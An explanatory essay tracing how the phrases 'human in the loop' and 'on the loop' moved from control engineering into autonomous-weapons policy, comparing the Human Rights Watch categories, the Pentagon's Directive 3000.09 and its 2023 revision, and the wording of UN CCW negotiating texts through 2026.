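The statute refers to the decision to fire, but it doesn't mention a loop or specify how many shots one decision may cover. The Christian Science Monitor describes a study for the programme which concluded that a team of officers could not run a battle in detail, because too much information would come in too fast. At first, people would make some of the decisions about which weapon to use against which target, and eventually computers would make them all. A commander who switched on such a shield would have made the affirmative decision that Congress required, but might then have had no part in any individual shot.

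The physicist Peter Zimmerman thought the requirement would fail for a different reason. *Man in Loop Can Only Be as Flawless as Computers* (Zimmerman, 1988) discusses the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which had just shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. The ship had a "man in the loop", a captain who made the final decision. But according to Zimmerman, the computers had classified the airliner as probably hostile, and the captain accepted the classification. The article appeared about two weeks after the shooting, before the Navy published its investigation, so its account of what the computers got wrong is not reliable.

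Zimmerman's larger argument does not depend on it. The commander of a space defence could not see the missiles, which would be beyond the curve of the Earth, and would have only the information the computers provided. The commander would therefore be poorly placed to overrule them. More time would not help much unless information also arrived from another source.

Zimmerman also imagined two such defences facing each other. American computers mistake a signal from a Soviet satellite for an attack on the US shield, and the man in the loop gives the order to fire at Soviet satellites. Soviet computers then correctly report that the Soviet shield is under attack. Each side's response becomes the other side's measurement, which makes this a feedback loop in the engineers' sense. It escalates out of control even with a person at two points in it.

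In 1965, Pedelty still used "the loop" only for control. By 1988, some twenty years before the Air Force's plan, the phrase could mean the process that leads to a decision.

The origin of "on the loop" is less clear. Reising and Taylor, introducing a study of uninhabited military vehicles, write that operators "will always be in the loop in some fashion". If "in" is that broad, it includes supervisors and no second preposition is needed. The 2009 plan does need one, but the phrase may be older. The plan puts "man on the loop" in quotation marks and uses it to explain another term, which suggests that some readers were expected to know it already. The phrase had reached official planning by May 2009, and an earlier briefing or technical paper could easily contain it.

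### Marra and McNeil's three attributes

Marra and McNeil considered the language of in, on and out too imprecise for regulating drones. They also wrote that when commentators argue about whether drone warfare leaves humans in, on or out of the loop, "it is the OODA Loop they are talking about".

This is clearly right for the 2009 plan, which they cite, but it is too strong as a general rule, because the glide bomb's data link is a control loop and the missile-defence debate did not need Boyd's ideas. Later writers are often vaguer. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), a law journal article on military AI, DiNapoli treats the loop as generally standing for a decision-making process.

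The control loop and Boyd's loop could easily merge. Marra and McNeil point out that Boyd's steps match the four stages of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished, from acquiring information to carrying out an action. They present this as engineers borrowing from Boyd, but the match alone doesn't establish that, since anyone who divides up a decision might arrive at a similar list. There is better evidence of a deliberate merger in a 2005 talk they cite by Berndt Brehmer of the Swedish National Defence College, who described it in the title as an amalgamation of Boyd's loop with the "cybernetic approach" (cybernetics is the study of feedback and control).

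Designers can automate each of Boyd's steps to a different degree, so the question "Is there a human in the loop?" needs a separate answer for each one.

To describe the machine itself, Marra and McNeil split autonomy into three attributes taken from work by the engineers Jones and Leammukda. Their example is a robot called Hal, which has to travel a mile down a road with a boulder in the way.

| Attribute | Hal with little autonomy | Hal with a lot of autonomy |
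|---|---|---|
| Frequency of operator interaction | Needs constant commands | Needs somebody to press "go" |
| Tolerance for environmental uncertainty | Cannot detect the boulder | Gets round obstacles that its programmers did not foresee |
| Level of assertiveness | Stops at any obstacle and waits for instructions | Changes its plan to reach its goal |

Assertiveness is the least familiar of these. Suppose Hal normally considers only actions with at least a 90 percent chance of success, and the only way past the boulder is a jump with an 80 percent chance. An unassertive Hal stops or calls for help, while a more assertive one lowers its threshold and jumps, at a 20 percent risk of crashing and damaging itself or its surroundings.

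The Tomahawk cruise missile of the 1991 Gulf War shows why the position of the human is not enough to describe a weapon's autonomy. Once launched, it hardly needed its operator, so by that measure alone it looks very advanced. But it could fly only over terrain already mapped and stored in its memory, and it could not switch targets or react to change. Marra and McNeil rate the weapons of its generation at 0 or 1 on an Air Force laboratory's autonomy scale that runs to 10.

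All three attributes describe the machine, though. How often Hal *needs* an operator is different from how often an operator can intervene, or knows enough to intervene usefully. None of them would measure the handicap of the students in Kessel and Wickens's experiment who had only watched.

Marra and McNeil argue that humans need never be completely absent from the loop, because customers and developers decide how much autonomy to build in. That is technically true, but they admit in a footnote that the military may be under great pressure to make weapons as advanced as possible. This pressure follows from Boyd's model, since a military customer can choose a slower system but has to expect its enemy to choose a faster one.

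### "The human is the loop"

In 2020, General Terrence O'Shaughnessy was head of US Northern Command and of NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for incoming missiles and aircraft. FedScoop reports that he told a Senate hearing on 13 February that the military had to get away from "'human in the loop,' or sometimes 'the human is the loop'". The alternative was a human *on* the loop. Potomac Officers Club's *USNORTHCOM Chief Wants AI at the Forefront of Decision-Making Loop* describes this as people still overseeing the automated system while the AI acts immediately.

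A human who *is* the loop presumably does every step by hand, including carrying data from one system to the next. O'Shaughnessy mentioned the "stovepiped" transmission of data from incompatible sensors in his opening statement, and if two systems cannot exchange data, somebody has to read one screen and type into another. That job is similar to the one done by the operators of a wartime anti-aircraft battery, who passed the measurements along to the guns. The general's joke may be the closest modern military usage comes to the engineers' original meaning.

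Neither account makes clear how much the AI would do. FedScoop describes a wish to automate detection systems, and an AI that raises the alarm immediately is a much smaller step than one that fires interceptors. Automation would not have solved O'Shaughnessy's other problem, which was inadequate sensors. In the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, Senator King asks whether the command has adequate sensors to tell "if something is coming over the top", meaning across the Arctic, and O'Shaughnessy replies, "We do not, sir". As Marra and McNeil say of Hal, faulty information at the first step affects every later step.

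The argument of the 1980s has returned almost unchanged. *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (Sherman, 2025) reports on the planned American missile shield. Lisa Porter, a former Pentagon research official, says in it that the shield's command system must make decisions without human input because of the timelines. Six months earlier, in February 2025, Section 224 was still in the government's compilation of the law. Unless Congress has changed it since, a shield that fired on missiles in the boost phase without a human decision would be illegal.

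Some campaigners would rather have the law require a delay. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, because with less time the operator may become a rubber stamp. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to time-critical defensive systems. The 1987 law covers such a system and requires a human decision, but sets no minimum time for it.

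## The three categories of Human Rights Watch and the Pentagon directive that avoids them

The U.S. Air Force plan of 2009 left political and military leaders to decide whether machines should make lethal decisions. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Two days later, the Department of Defense issued *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09. It was any country's first public policy on such weapons, and it allows them if senior officials approve.

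Human Rights Watch sorted weapons by whether a person is in, on or out of the loop. The Pentagon directive has its own classes and never uses the word "loop". Even so, many people, including American officers, have come to believe that it requires a human in the loop.

### In, on and out as weapons categories

*Losing Humanity* classifies robotic weapons by how much humans are involved when the weapons select targets and deliver force. A human-in-the-loop weapon can do this only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon can do it under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon can do it without any human input or interaction.

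Armed drones of the time were human-in-the-loop weapons, because a person made the final decision to fire. Human Rights Watch wrote that people often divide robotic weapons into these categories, and it quoted the Air Force's sentence about humans moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop". So the campaigners knew the military usage, but they narrowed the loop from Boyd's whole cycle to selecting a target and attacking it.

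Human Rights Watch wanted to ban "fully autonomous weapons", a term it also applied to weapons with a human on the loop if supervision was so limited that that person was effectively out of the loop. A note cites Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured autonomous weapons but thought oversight would fail if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

Drone swarms show how the rule works. In tests in August 2012, one operator commanded a swarm with a laptop and a military radio. Formally, that operator was on the loop. But many experts doubted that one person could oversee dozens or hundreds of aircraft, so Human Rights Watch warned that a swarm could in practice be an out-of-the-loop weapon. In later experiments by Porat and colleagues, an operator could manage the missions of only three drones, which makes the doubt look reasonable.

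The rule takes into account whether the supervisor can do the job, which the term "on the loop" does not specify. But it sets no minimum time to intervene and no maximum number of weapons per supervisor. A government that signed the proposed ban would need to know which of its weapons were banned.

Human Rights Watch also used the categories in cases its definitions do not cover. It wrote that humans were still "on the loop" with the X-47B, an experimental naval aircraft whose operator started flights with mouse clicks and then monitored them. The operator was supervising flight, and none of the three definitions applies because the prototype had no weapons.

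### Who selected the target

The directive's classes depend on who selected the target:

- **Semi-autonomous:** once activated, the weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a person has selected.
- **Autonomous:** once activated, the weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by a person.
- **Human-supervised autonomous:** an autonomous weapon whose design lets operators step in and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

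A semi-autonomous weapon may, on its own, search for possible targets, identify them, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as a person decides which targets to attack.

Weapons of every class must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because the standard includes commanders, the judgment could come from someone far from the weapon, well before it fires.

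The standard comes with some practical conditions. A weapon must finish its attack within the time its commander and operators intended. If it can't, it must break off or request more input. Trained operators must be able to understand its displays, get feedback on its status, and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

Some weapons also need a *senior review*. Two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest-ranking American officer, must approve the weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. They check the design, the testing, the training and the legal review. The Department of Defense exempted three groups in 2012:

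- semi-autonomous weapons
- human-supervised autonomous weapons that defend a crewed base or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, provided they do not select people as targets
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of jamming, against equipment

The directive therefore permits an autonomous weapon that kills people if three officials approve it twice. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive any part of the review except the legal one.

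### Matching the two vocabularies

Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, published in April 2013, compared the two vocabularies. The first two columns below follow that comparison.

| *Losing Humanity* | Closest class in the directive | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous | A person has to choose the target but need not command each shot |
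| On the loop | Human-supervised autonomous | Human Rights Watch disregards a supervisor who can do very little; the directive goes by the design |
| Out of the loop | Autonomous | The directive's class also includes supervised weapons |
| Automatic defence weapons, which the proposed ban would not cover | Human-supervised autonomous | Human Rights Watch does not regard them as autonomous |

The third row probably causes the most confusion. Human Rights Watch's categories don't overlap, whereas the directive counts supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon. If the Pentagon announces an autonomous weapon, it may mean a gun that a sailor supervises and can switch off, but a reader who equates "autonomous" with "out of the loop" will assume that no one is supervising it.

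The directive's definitions also overlap. A semi-autonomous weapon is *intended* to attack only targets an operator has chosen, while an autonomous weapon *can* choose its own. A missile that can find a target by itself fits both definitions if the pilot firing it intends it to hit only one particular aircraft. The directive resolves this by listing such missiles as semi-autonomous.

Human Rights Watch and the Pentagon are closer on supervision than they appear in the table. The directive requires that operators be able to stop a supervised weapon "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so a design that never left them enough time should not qualify as supervised. But operators who are able to intervene may not do so, as Riley's experiment with pilots showed.

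### A missile and a ship's gun

The AIM-120 is an American air-to-air missile with its own radar. A pilot selects an enemy aircraft and fires. Near the end of the flight, the radar switches on, searches the airspace ahead and guides the missile to what it finds.

The directive classes homing missiles like the AIM-120 as semi-autonomous if pilots follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in the search area when the seeker switches on. Human Rights Watch's scheme would class the AIM-120 as a human-in-the-loop weapon because it does not fly without a human command. A control engineer would say that nobody is in the loop once the missile is homing by itself, as with the glide bomb.

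The two policy vocabularies agree about this missile only because of how pilots use it. If another aircraft strays into the search area, the missile may attack it regardless of which target the pilot chose.

Michael Horowitz is a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), he imagines a successor missile that recognises its target by computer vision and that nobody can call back. He finds human judgment in this case too, because a commander authorised the use of force and an operator launched the missile.

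The missile's class would depend on the order it was given. Under the Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a particular flight of enemy aircraft is a "specific target group", but a model of aircraft is not. The missile is therefore semi-autonomous if the pilot sends it after one formation of bombers, but if the pilot sends it to find any bomber of the same model, it is autonomous, or "out of the loop" in Human Rights Watch's terms.

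The Israeli Harpy drone already works like the second case. Gregory Allen describes it in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary for the Washington research institute CSIS. In autonomous mode, the Harpy circles over an area for up to nine hours, waits for a signal that matches an enemy radar in its library, and attacks the source. Its manufacturer openly calls it autonomous.

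*Losing Humanity* lists the Harpy among the "precursors" in which people still control decisions to use lethal force. That is hard to reconcile with the report's definitions, since no person chooses which radar the Harpy attacks. A note in the report cites the roboticist Noel Sharkey's objection that a Harpy could not tell an air-defence radar from one that an enemy had put on a school.

The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended ships against missiles and aircraft since 1980, changes category depending on its mode. According to Horowitz, a person normally controls it directly, which puts a human in the loop. If more threats arrive than a person can handle, the operator switches it to automatic mode and it engages them by itself. It is then a human-supervised autonomous weapon, and the directive exempts it from senior review because it defends a crewed ship.

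It is less certain that anybody is really *on* the loop in automatic mode. Human Rights Watch quotes the writer Peter Singer on the land-based version, C-RAM, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells. Singer wrote that the operator has half a second to override it and that few operators will challenge the machine. A practised reaction takes about a quarter of a second, and the gun can fire at least 25 rounds in the full half-second.

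Human Rights Watch's rule about nominal supervision would seem to put C-RAM out of the loop and under the ban. *Losing Humanity* instead calls such weapons "automatic", meaning that they carry out a pre-programmed sequence in a structured setting, like a robot arm that paints cars. They stay in one place and shoot at munitions, which are good reasons to treat them leniently. But these reasons concern the target and the surroundings, so the position of the human does not determine how the weapons are treated.

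Published accounts disagree about what C-RAM's operator does. According to a US Army publication, the operator certifies the target, which puts a human in the loop. Singer describes only a veto, so the human would be on the loop. These roles correspond to levels 5 and 6, respectively, on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

### The requirement that many people read into the directive

In April 2013, Human Rights Watch announced its comparison in a news release, writing that the directive "for now, requires a human being to be 'in-the-loop'" in decisions about lethal force. It also calls this a "basic requirement" in the comparison itself.

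Human Rights Watch treated the directive's senior review as a way to waive a ban, and called the directive the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons. The directive sets out a procedure for approval and contains no ban. Even if it did contain one, "in the loop" would be too strong a description of it, because it lets supervised weapons defend ships and bases without senior review, and Human Rights Watch itself classes those weapons as *on* the loop.

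American officers also said, mistakenly, that policy required a human in the loop. In February 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that the military lacked "the authority to have a human out of the loop" and that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle "at some point to authorize the engagement". Two months later General Mike Murray, head of Army Futures Command, said that current policy required a human in the decision-making process for a lethal attack on another person.

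In a CSIS commentary, Allen wrote that Pelini "is simply wrong." Allen noted that the directive contains no such requirement and expressly exempts some of the uses Pelini thought it forbade. Pelini, an officer responsible for stopping incoming drones, believed he could not use automation that the directive permitted.

Pelini's "at some point" allows a more charitable reading. If the decision cycle includes the commander who sends a weapon into battle, it always includes a human. Horowitz similarly says that a person is always responsible for authorising force, and attributes the confusion to mixing up this operational loop with the tactical one, in which a weapon finds and hits its target. But Pelini referred to authorising the *engagement*, which more naturally means the individual attack.

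The text supports Allen and Horowitz, since neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of the directive mentions a loop. Horowitz adds that the omission was intentional. He headed the office that wrote the revision, so he is well placed to know, though he is also defending his own work.

The belief may have lasted because it matched what the Pentagon was doing. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review, and in 2022 Allen wrote that no part of the department had tried to get a weapon through that review. An officer who saw no approved weapons outside the exemptions could easily conclude that the rules prohibited such weapons.

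### "Judgment" and the trouble with "appropriate"

According to Horowitz, loop language implies that somebody watches a weapon continuously, which is not true even of many conventional weapons, such as unguided shells that nobody can call back after firing. Horowitz uses "judgment" to mean an informed human decision *before* the use of force, by somebody who remains accountable for it. This definition also suits a military that expects to fight in the Pacific without reliable communications. If a weapon needs a command for each shot, an enemy can disable it by jamming the link.

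American officials have opposed "meaningful human control", the campaigners' preferred standard, for a similar reason. Horowitz writes that it implies a level of supervision that many existing guided weapons do not meet.

Human Rights Watch mainly objects that the directive does not define "appropriate." In a 2013 comparison, it asked whether one operator in charge of a dozen on-the-loop weapons would meet the standard, which the directive does not settle. It conceded that a concrete definition was difficult at that stage, but thought the Pentagon would need one if it pursued greater autonomy.

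A single definition might not work, because the level of human judgment required depends on the weapon and its surroundings. Horowitz expects an autonomous tank, which could encounter almost anything on a battlefield, to need much more oversight than an aircraft that hunts bombers. The rules on time limits, displays and training also make the standard somewhat more specific.

Still, those rules do not limit how many attacks one decision can cover or how long it remains valid. In another of Horowitz's examples, a commander sends autonomous aircraft to shoot down enemy bombers, and they launch missiles at each bomber they identify. Horowitz counts the commander's authorisation as human judgment over all of these launches. The American law of 1987 on missile defence also set neither limit.

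### The revision of January 2023

The Department of Defense reviews its directives every ten years, and it issued the new version of this one on 25 January 2023. The new version kept the definition of an autonomous weapon almost word for word. It also kept the two-stage review, the possibility of a waiver and the standard of "appropriate" human judgment, still without defining "appropriate".

Several changes affect the human role:

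- **Names:** "Human-supervised" became "operator-supervised". An operator is still by definition a person.
- **Limits on an attack:** A weapon now has to stay within an intended geographic area as well as an intended time, and otherwise break off or ask for more input.
- **Exemptions:** Supervised weapons that attack only equipment can now defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels without senior review. In 2012 the exemption covered only places and vehicles with people in them.
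- **Lost communications:** The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles not to start choosing their own targets if the link failed. The new version drops that sentence, but a semi-autonomous weapon loses its exemption from senior review if it has any mode in which it is intended to act autonomously.
- **Repeat reviews:** An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially.

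The last change partly answers the question in Allen's commentary of whether every retraining of a machine-learning model would restart a weapon's approval process, since small updates do not. The approval checklist also grew from 11 requirements to 14.

Human Rights Watch criticised the removal of several references to "control" from the directive. The 2012 version, for example, aimed to prevent "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", while the new one refers only to failures. At a briefing, an unnamed Pentagon official said the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment, and that it was "cleaner" to concentrate on judgment.

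Human Rights Watch replied that control covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. The distinction matters for a weapon that nobody can call back, because its operator can realize a second after launch that the attack is a mistake and be unable to stop it. The revision did not remove the word "control" entirely, since a semi-autonomous weapon still requires "operator control" over the choice of targets.

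The directive may change. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, and in July *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) was still debating what the definitions should be.

### The exception for nuclear weapons

The Pentagon did choose loop language for nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Horowitz quotes, it promises to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This loop is much wider than the one in *Losing Humanity* because "informing" extends it to the information that reaches the president, as well as the order and the launch. Horowitz finds "in the loop" awkward here too, but thinks it arguably makes sense for weapons so destructive.

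France, the United Kingdom and the United States made a similar commitment in a joint working paper in 2022. They promised "human control and involvement", as quoted in SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025), without relying on the term "loop".

In October 2024 the Biden administration wrote the American commitment into its rules for AI. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) barred agencies from certain uses of AI, including removing the human "in the loop" from nuclear decisions. PBS's *New AI rules for national security agencies balance tech's promise* described this as a ban on any system that would automate the deployment of nuclear weapons.

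That framework is almost certainly no longer in force. The June 2026 memorandum rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's memorandum on AI, together with "associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* describes it as a subsidiary document that the Biden memorandum called for, so it is hard to see what else the phrase would cover.

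The public text of the new memorandum has no nuclear clause and does not mention the Nuclear Posture Review, so it does not change that commitment. The memorandum also orders a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, which could contain a nuclear rule.

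## United Nations weapons talks: from position in a loop to human control

Directive 3000.09 binds only the American armed forces. Rules that bind many countries need a treaty, and since 2014 governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes this 1980 convention as a framework for prohibiting or restricting weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its rules are in five protocols, each covering one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers.

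Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, counts 128 member states. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a rule or strike out a word. Any phrase about the human role must therefore be acceptable both to governments that want a ban and to those building the weapons, so a vague phrase is more likely to be adopted than a precise one.

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the members held expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a standing Group of Governmental Experts to continue the work.

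### Heyns and the "wider loop"

The loop terms had reached the UN a year before the first of those meetings. Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, was the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings. In an April 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, he asked governments to suspend the development and use of "lethal autonomous robotics". He defined these much as the Pentagon defines autonomous weapons.

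Heyns called a supervisor who can override such a weapon a "human on the loop", but he doubted that the override would be much use. The machine may decide in nanoseconds, and the supervisor may have no access to the information behind its decision. Heyns considered such a supervisor out of the loop in practice. Human Rights Watch had already written that weak supervision amounts to none. Heyns's point about information goes further, because extra time would not help a supervisor who cannot find out why the weapon chose its target.

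He also wrote that people would remain in a "wider loop", where they would set the machine's goals, decide when to activate it and switch it off if necessary.

The Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles until it detects an enemy radar, has a human in the wider loop because somebody launches it, but not in the narrower one, because nobody chooses the radar it attacks. A treaty that required "a human in the loop" would therefore ban the Harpy only if it meant the narrower loop. It would then also ban the automatic mode of guns that defend ships against missiles, which navies are unlikely to give up.

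Many delegations moved to other terms, probably for two reasons. One is that "the loop" was ambiguous. Delegates could have defined it, but then the meaning of "in the loop" would have depended entirely on that definition. The other is that having a person in the loop guarantees very little, even when the loop is narrow.

### The fire button

Article 36 is a British campaign group named after the treaty article that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. In 2013, the British government was assuring Parliament that its weapons would always be under human control. The group asked what that control would consist of and called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks.

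Richard Moyes of Article 36 and the political scientist Heather Roff explained the idea in a 2016 paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*. Their first premise is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. Their second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer signals it, without understanding the situation, does not have control in any substantive sense.

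Suppose the signal is a light, and the operator sits in a room with no window or screen and presses the button whenever the light comes on. The weapon cannot fire without the operator, so a human is in the loop, at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. But if the computer mistakes a hospital for a barracks, the light comes on and the operator fires at the hospital. The weapon would hit the same targets if an engineer wired the light directly to the trigger.

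The operator could refuse to press, but has no reason to refuse one light rather than another because they all look the same.

Roff and Moyes list what control would need:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings
- human judgment and action in time, including a chance to intervene
- accountability for what happens

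The operator with the light lacks the information, while the operator of C-RAM, the gun that shoots down rockets, may have it but has half a second to use it. The list separates these two failures, but the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" do not.

The phrase "meaningful human control" doesn't specify how much information or time is enough. Roff and Moyes wanted a broad word and treated "meaningful" as an invitation to governments to work out the content. At the first expert meeting, in May 2014, some delegations thought the idea useful and others wanted to study it further. Governments could support the idea without knowing which of their weapons they would have to give up, which helps explain why it was popular and why it met suspicion.

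### Control or judgment

The United States preferred the standard in its own directive, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a working paper for the Geneva group in August 2018, it used the campaigners' button example to argue against them. It argued that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon but exercise hardly any judgment if they pressed the button by reflex whenever the weapon recommended a strike.

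The Americans also argued that automation can help put a commander's judgment into effect. A pilot who fires a homing missile gives up control of its steering, but the missile may be more likely to hit the target the pilot chose. A rule requiring more manual control could therefore lead to more mistakes.

Both arguments are effective against the crude idea that control means having a hand on a switch. They are less effective against Roff and Moyes, whose list already includes information and judgment. Neither side would accept that the operator with the light has adequate control.

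The sides differ more over how much force a single decision can cover. Article 36 called for human control over each individual attack, because the laws of war require commanders to judge, for each attack, whether the target is military, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and what precautions are feasible. If a commander could authorise a month of strikes across a whole region as one "attack", those judgments could be made only in very general terms. The American standard refers to "the use of force" without specifying its scale, so in Horowitz's view a commander who sends autonomous aircraft after enemy bombers meets the standard with a single order. Someone applying Article 36's standard would first ask how long the aircraft would operate, over what area and against how many bombers.

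### Human involvement across a weapon's life

In 2018 the group's chair, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Gill, tried to avoid the dispute by asking *when* people are involved. The group's report that year listed points in a weapon's life when people can be involved. Delegates called a diagram of these points the "sunrise slide" because it arranged them in a half-circle. The examples below are for an imaginary drone that hunts radars.

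| Point in the weapon's life | A human decision about the drone |
|---|---|
| Political direction before development | Whether to have such drones at all |
| Research and development | Which radar signals it can recognise |
| Testing, evaluation and certification | How many false matches are acceptable |
| Deployment, training, command and control | Who may launch it, and where |
| Use and abort | Whether to launch it now, and whether to call it back |
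| Assessment after use | Whether it hit the right thing, and what to change |

The weapons categories "in the loop" and "on the loop" cover only the fifth row. The fourth row may matter more. For example, if a commander sends the drone over open sea, where every radar belongs to a warship, the drone is unlikely to hit a school.

Counting points of involvement can also make almost any weapon look well controlled. People design, test and buy landmines, and soldiers decide where to lay them, so a mine involves human decisions at most of the points in the table. But nobody decides whether it explodes under a soldier or, ten years later, under a farmer. People who make decisions early in a weapon's life control an attack only as far as they could foresee its circumstances.

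In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, highlights the agreement that "human responsibility" for decisions on the use of weapons and force "must be retained". The principle the group added in 2019 covers "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life and should ensure compliance with the law. How much interaction is needed depends on the circumstances and the weapon.

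Everyone could accept "interaction" because it didn't commit them to either control or judgment. The operator with the light, for example, interacts with a machine. "Responsibility" is a stronger word, but it settles who answers for an attack afterwards and doesn't require that person to have controlled it. A ship's captain is responsible even for a collision that happens while the captain is asleep.

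Agreement remained difficult after that. The group's main conclusion in its 2023 report was that states must not use such weapons if they are "incapable of being used in compliance" with the laws of war. Moyes, in *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023), calls the report disappointing. The conclusion is close to a tautology, since it was already unlawful to use a weapon that cannot comply with the law.

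### Ekelhof on targeting

The Dutch researcher Merel Ekelhof objected to a picture that both camps tended to share, in which one operator faces one weapon. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) and *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she compared it with how armed forces actually choose and attack targets. NATO's procedure has six phases:

1. The commander sets the aims of the operation and the limits on it.
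2. Analysts find possible targets, study them and check that they are lawful.
3. Specialists work out which weapon would have the intended effect, and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. The commander decides, and assigns the job to a unit.
5. The unit plans the mission in detail and carries it out.
6. Others assess the result, which feeds into the next round.

Suppose an air force plans to bomb an arms depot with a satellite-guided bomb. Before the pilot takes off, other people choose the depot, supply its coordinates, pick the bomb and estimate who might be nearby. The aircraft's computer calculates when to release the bomb. Cloud may prevent the pilot from ever seeing the depot. The pilot releases the bomb, and it steers itself to the coordinates.

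Under the weapons categories, this is clearly a human in the loop. But the pilot contributes only a small part of the human control and knows little more about the target than the operator with the light. The difference is that other people looked at the depot and made decisions about it before the pilot's signal. Ekelhof therefore describes control as *distributed* through the organisation. Asking whether somebody is in "the" loop, meaning the last step before the explosion, misses most of that control.

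This description seems right, and it creates a problem for the campaigners. If meaningful control requires the person who fires to understand the target, ordinary bombing often lacks it. The campaigners would have to either condemn much of what air forces already do or count the work of people far from the weapon as part of that control.

In a long process, though, information can go out of date. If a school bus breaks down beside the depot an hour after the analysts finish, their work no longer reflects what is there, and only somebody looking at the depot can correct it. People late in the process also tend to accept what they receive, as Zimmerman believed the captain of the *Vincennes* had done. With enough people involved, each can assume that somebody else did the checking. Ekelhof's account shows where to look for control, but not whether a given operation has enough of it. An operation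 could have too little even with hundreds of people taking part.

Her argument also means that software can reduce human control without any change to the weapon. If a program produces the list of targets in the second phase, the pilot's job stays the same.

### The negotiating text of December 2025

From 2024 the group worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" for the weapons' use and effects to comply with international law. This wording combines the rival standards, the American "judgement" and the campaigners' "control", and its "context-appropriate" resembles the directive's "appropriate". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs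 into details of elements* (2025) reports that delegates at the September 2025 session had already argued about what the combination meant.

Unlike the directive's standard, this one comes with limits on the attack itself. States should:

- keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
- make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
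- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, for example by learning during use
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects

This list does not require a person to approve each attack, so it does not require a human in the loop in Human Rights Watch's sense. It does not require a human on the loop either, because of the "and/or". A weapon that nobody can call back would be acceptable on this point if it switched itself off after, say, an hour.

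The draft instead limits what can happen while nobody is watching. It also addresses how many attacks one decision can cover, which the directive does not specify. The draft sets no number, but a state that accepted it would have to choose one.

Four standards, applied to two cases, come out like this:

| Standard | The operator who fires when a light comes on | The commander who sends autonomous aircraft after bombers |
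|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Passes | Passes only if "the loop" includes the order to launch |
| Meaningful human control | Fails | Depends on what the commander knows and how far the order stretches |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Fails | Passes, in Horowitz's view |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Fails | Could pass, with limits on time, area and number of engagements |

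The draft defines a weapon as autonomous if it can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if an operator set the target's parameters beforehand. The Harpy's library of enemy radars therefore would not exclude it from this definition.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, considered a later draft, from July 2026, good enough to start treaty negotiations. But its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks for two additions. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The second, which had been in earlier drafts, would let autonomous weapons target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

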